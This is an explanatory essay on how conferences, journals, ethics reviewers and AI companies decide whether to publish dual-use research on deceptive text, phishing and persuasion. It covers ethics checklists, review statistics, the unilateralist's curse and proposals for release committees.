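In computer science, conferences publish much of the important work, and until recently many had no rule about harm to society. For example, EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a 2019 paper on software that predicts prison sentences from Chinese court records. Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, asked whether the conference should have published it and who should have made that decision.

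They criticised the study for removing the defendants' first names but not their surnames, and for not mentioning any ethical review. But the call for papers covered only matters such as anonymity, originality and honest reporting, so the reviewers had no ethical rule to apply. Other researchers had also presented similar datasets at major conferences. A rule written after the dispute could guide later authors, but applying it to this paper would have punished people for breaking a rule that did not yet exist.

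For 2020, EMNLP asked authors to follow a code of ethics and reserved the right to reject papers that did not. Leins and colleagues welcomed this but noted that the code is deliberately abstract, with principles such as "avoid harm". Reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether this principle forbids printing a phishing template.

NeurIPS went further the same year and required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Reviewers could also refer a paper to ethics experts. A year later, in 2021, new chairs replaced the statement with a checklist after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility.

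NeurIPS (2026) still uses a checklist, and its code of ethics now has a clause on deception. Under the code, researchers should say whether their approach could help someone commit fraud, impersonate public figures or influence politics. They should also release high-risk models with safeguards, such as a code of conduct for users, and provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. These duties can conflict in a phishing study, and the code does not explain which comes first. It also prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity", which, read literally, could rule out much phishing research.

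The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs EMNLP and several other conferences, has a shared reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. Its checklist asks authors whether they discussed the risks of their work, such as disinformation and fake profiles. ACL Rolling Review says that authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and that this answer alone is not grounds for rejection. They must discuss their work's effect on society even if an ethics board has approved the work. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), readers can see the completed checklists of accepted papers, starting with EMNLP 2025.

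Other conferences have made different choices. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, required an impact statement in 2025 but offered a stock sentence for authors who saw nothing specific to discuss. USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, asked its 2025 authors to discuss ethics and to share their artefacts or explain why they could not. Sharing by default makes sense for most security research, but it means that an author who wants to withhold a phishing program must justify doing so.

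### Dual-use statements in journals

Some journals ask authors to declare dual-use research, under rules written mainly for biology and weapons. The publisher MDPI's policy, *Research and Publication Ethics*, covers research that could seriously threaten public health or national security. Authors must flag the risk in the manuscript and explain it in a cover letter, and the paper can go to reviewers only if the benefits outweigh the risks. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, allows editors to arrange a separate peer review of the dual-use risk.

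The examples in both policies include biological, nuclear and chemical threats, so an author could reasonably conclude that a paper on fake reviews is exempt. Francia and colleagues nevertheless included a dual-use statement in their text-message study, published in an MDPI journal in August 2026. Publishers are still comparing their methods, even in biology. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* describes a September 2025 meeting where publishers discussed author declarations and other checks for the life sciences.

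| Who checks | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| University board | Mostly the treatment of participants | Usually, refuse to approve the study |
| NeurIPS | Compliance with its code, including the deception clause | Program chairs can reject a paper or withdraw its published status |
| ACL Rolling Review and its conferences | Compliance with the ACL code, and whether authors addressed real concerns | Reject the paper, or reject it without review for misleading checklist answers |
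| MDPI journals | Threats to public health or national security | Decline to send the paper to reviewers |
| Springer journals | Whether the benefit outweighs the risk of misuse | Decline, retract or remove the paper |

None of these conferences or journals can keep a paper off the internet. Authors often post a preprint, a public version that has not been peer reviewed, before or while a conference considers the work. NeurIPS accepts papers that are already online, and ACL stopped restricting preprints during review in February 2024. By the time a reviewer objects to a prompt, people may have been copying it for months. A conference can still deny the authors credit for the paper, which matters to their careers.

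### What ethics reviewers do with flagged papers

At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers comment on papers that other reviewers have flagged, and the authors can reply. Only the program chairs, not the ethics reviewers, can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and they can do so "in extreme cases" however good the science is.

ACL has a similar system. Its *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* estimate that about 4% of submissions get a full ethics review, usually by one person. That reviewer may object that the authors ignored how others could misuse their work. But the same document says ethics chairs should look only at how the authors carried out the research, which seems to exclude misuse by others.

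Reviewers' threshold for concern is an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. Printing prompts is normal in deceptive-text research, so a paper that prints them can pass even if the norm is bad.

Reviewers also have to decide which papers to flag. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) write that a sensitive topic such as misinformation does not by itself call for a full review. This is sensible, because otherwise every paper on detecting misinformation would go to the ethics committee. Alikhani and Prabhakaran also complain that the great majority of flags come with no justification, which wastes the time of the people who have to sort them.

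ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* records what happened to flagged papers. These five conferences show the range.

| Conference | Papers flagged | Given an ethics review | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
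| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The figures cover every kind of ethical problem, including underpaid annotators and exposed personal data, so they do not show how often misuse was the issue. Few rejections might mean that authors behave well, that they fix problems when asked, or that the reviews have little influence on decisions. The last explanation is plausible for EACL 2026, because the program chairs sent out their decisions before meeting the ethics chair.

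Conditional acceptance may do more good than rejection. Bender (2024), who has chaired such a committee, explains that its members reread the final version to check whether the authors have dealt with the problem. For example, they could ask a team to replace a working phishing template with a description. This would help if the team had not already posted the template.

### What authors write and what they do

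The NeurIPS experiment of 2020 produced the best evidence on ethics statements. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, close to the length of a 191-word example that NeurIPS had given authors. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

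Opting out was most common in theory papers (25%) and rare in applied ones (2%). This is reassuring because theorems are harder to misuse than text generators. But authors wrote more about benefits than harms, using synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that authors had an incentive to play down harm and little reason to engage deeply.

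These measures show what authors wrote, not how carefully they thought. Word counts can't distinguish an honest short statement from an evasive one, and the dataset leaves out rejected papers. The data also come from the first year of the requirement, when authors had few examples to follow. Most importantly, we don't know whether writing a statement led anybody to withhold a dataset or change a project.

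Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language processing between April and June 2022. Of those who replied, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group (31.8%) said they did nothing to prevent misuse, and another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support.

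The gap between concern and action is believable, but the numbers are uncertain. The survey was finished by 48 of the 256 people who started it, and almost all of them were in Europe or North America. Even in a random sample of 48, the margin of error on the 46% would be about 14 points either way. People who finish 23 questions about dual use probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the true share who take no steps could well be higher. The survey also closed months before ChatGPT came out, so attitudes may have changed since.

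The 2024 survey of text-generation researchers by van Miltenburg is more recent but smaller. It went to a mailing list of 400 to 500 people and drew 23 replies, or about 5%. Van Miltenburg says the respondents are presumably not representative and doesn't count how many gave each answer, so the survey is useful for its range of opinions. Suggested remedies included making work as open as possible, so that others can criticise it, and requiring ethics boards to assess research proposals. These two remedies can conflict when a board wants something kept private.

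### When the most optimistic team decides

Even if every team thinks carefully about misuse, leaving each to decide alone makes harmful publication more likely. Suppose five teams independently discover the same phishing method, and publishing it in full would do $125,000 of net harm. Nobody knows the true figure, and the teams' honest estimates of the net effect are −$300,000, −$200,000, −$125,000, −$50,000 and +$50,000.

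Suppose five teams have the same method for generating deceptive text, and each estimates how much good or harm publishing it would do. Even if the average of their estimates is right and four teams hold back, the fifth may publish because it believes the paper will do good, which makes the method available to fraudsters. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic of them, whose estimate is also the most likely to be too high.

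The problem grows with the number of teams. If each team independently has a 10% chance of mistaking this harmful paper for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one publishes is 10% with one team, 41% with five and 65% with ten. But researchers who read the same literature tend to make the same mistakes, so the real increase is probably smaller.

If the five teams in this example pooled their judgement by voting and following the majority, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall from 41% to under 1%. Asking researchers to be more responsible would not solve the problem, because none of these teams is careless or racing for credit. A team that can't consult the others can still ask itself why nobody else has published something so easy to find. Others may have found it and thought it too dangerous.

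A vote takes effort to organise, so it makes sense only for the few releases that are both harmful and hard to replace.

### Votes, expert pools and committees

In a 2019 essay for The Gradient defending Grover's release, Rowan Zellers proposed letting reviewers vote on whether to publish a potentially dangerous model's full weights. Authors would upload the model to a site for research papers, and people would study the code of a smaller version before the vote. The decision would then depend on a collective judgement instead of the most optimistic one, at least for teams that agreed to take part.

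The voters would probably not represent the people at risk. In data collected by Ashurst and colleagues, 67% of papers had an author at a North American institution and only three had one at an African institution. Researchers might also vote for release because they want to use the model themselves. If anyone can join the vote, deceivers can too, since it is hard to verify who is really a researcher.

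Partnership on AI has made six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It has also suggested a pool of experts who would advise on difficult cases under confidentiality agreements. The pool could include security specialists, social scientists and people from affected communities, so its members would know more about fraud than most authors or peer reviewers. But authors would have to ask for the advice, and those most optimistic about the risks are the least likely to think they need it.

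The organisation is right that the different checks have to fit together. In one of its hypothetical cases, a team withholds training data as a precaution, and a conference that requires public data then rejects its paper. Conferences could avoid this by letting a reviewer inspect the data privately.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, has the most detailed proposal, although it is for AI safety research rather than deceptive text. When a team wants to withhold something, a committee would consider the request. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one external expert. They would have to record:

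- who could misuse the material, how, and at what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- what level of access they chose
- when, or under what condition, they will look at the decision again

A public log would list the type of material withheld, the level of access, the review date and the names of the committee members. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, and at least half its members would have to be new.

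Several parts of this would work well for deceptive text. A required review date would make somebody reconsider open-ended restrictions like the one on Czybik and colleagues' code. Francia and colleagues won't share their personalised messages even on request, partly because they have not confirmed an outside process for controlling access. An established committee could help provide such a process.

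But Navaie's committee meets only when a team wants to withhold something, so the procedure is a good check on unnecessary secrecy but wouldn't apply to the fifth team in the phishing example. To cover both mistakes, a conference or funder would have to require the same review before a team releases certain artefacts, such as working phishing programs.

### Company rules on persuasion

AI companies make their own decisions about the models that much of this research uses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tracks in its models and when it must add safeguards. The first version, from 2023, included persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. The company said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for users, which limit political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Its 2026 threat reports come from such investigations.

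There is a reasonable case for this approach. If propagandists' main problem is reaching people, a test of how persuasively a model writes is a poor measure of the danger, and OpenAI learns more by watching what its users do. But investigators catch misuse only after it has started, while a tracked category commits a company to measuring an ability before release. Without that commitment, the public depends more on outside experiments such as those of Hackenburg and colleagues, which is a good reason to publish their findings.

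### The case against gatekeepers

Giving more people the power to block a paper makes it more likely that a good paper will be blocked by mistake, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Suppose a paper would do more good than harm, and five bodies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If any one of them can veto it, the chance that it is blocked is 41%. A funder, a university, a company, a conference and a journal could easily each hold a veto over the same paper. A single committee that decides by majority would wrongly block fewer papers than separate vetoes would.

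Ethics review also takes time, and ACL recommends allowing two to three weeks for it. That is tolerable for a conference paper but could be too long for a warning about a phishing technique already in use. Partnership on AI worries that researchers will avoid a process that is too cumbersome, and suggests clearing low-risk work quickly.

Bias is a particular danger in research on propaganda, because governments are often the propagandists. ACL acknowledges that ethics reviewers may be pressured by their institutions or governments, and advises giving each paper to a reviewer from another country. This helps if the reviewer's government has no interest in the paper, but it doesn't solve the more common problem that a reviewer may see one side's campaign as propaganda and the other's as public information.

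Gatekeepers can also be hard to hold to account. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but a rejected paper becomes public there only if its authors choose. If the chairs wrongly reject a study on ethical grounds, outsiders may never learn of it. Navaie proposes naming the people who decide. That would make them more careful, but in a case about state propaganda it would also tell the government whom to pressure. A log could list the institution and the reasons while an independent auditor keeps the decision-makers' names.

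Finally, gatekeeping tends to favour large companies. They can pay for review boards and lawyers, which a small university group or a fact-checking charity can't. Partnership on AI also warns that a company may call its secrecy responsible when it wants to protect its intellectual property. The risk is greatest when the company controls access to the model outsiders want to study. A company that can veto its partners' papers, as OpenAI could with GPT-2, may be tempted to use that power against an embarrassing result. An outside body should therefore make such decisions, and the company should be able to give evidence but not vote.
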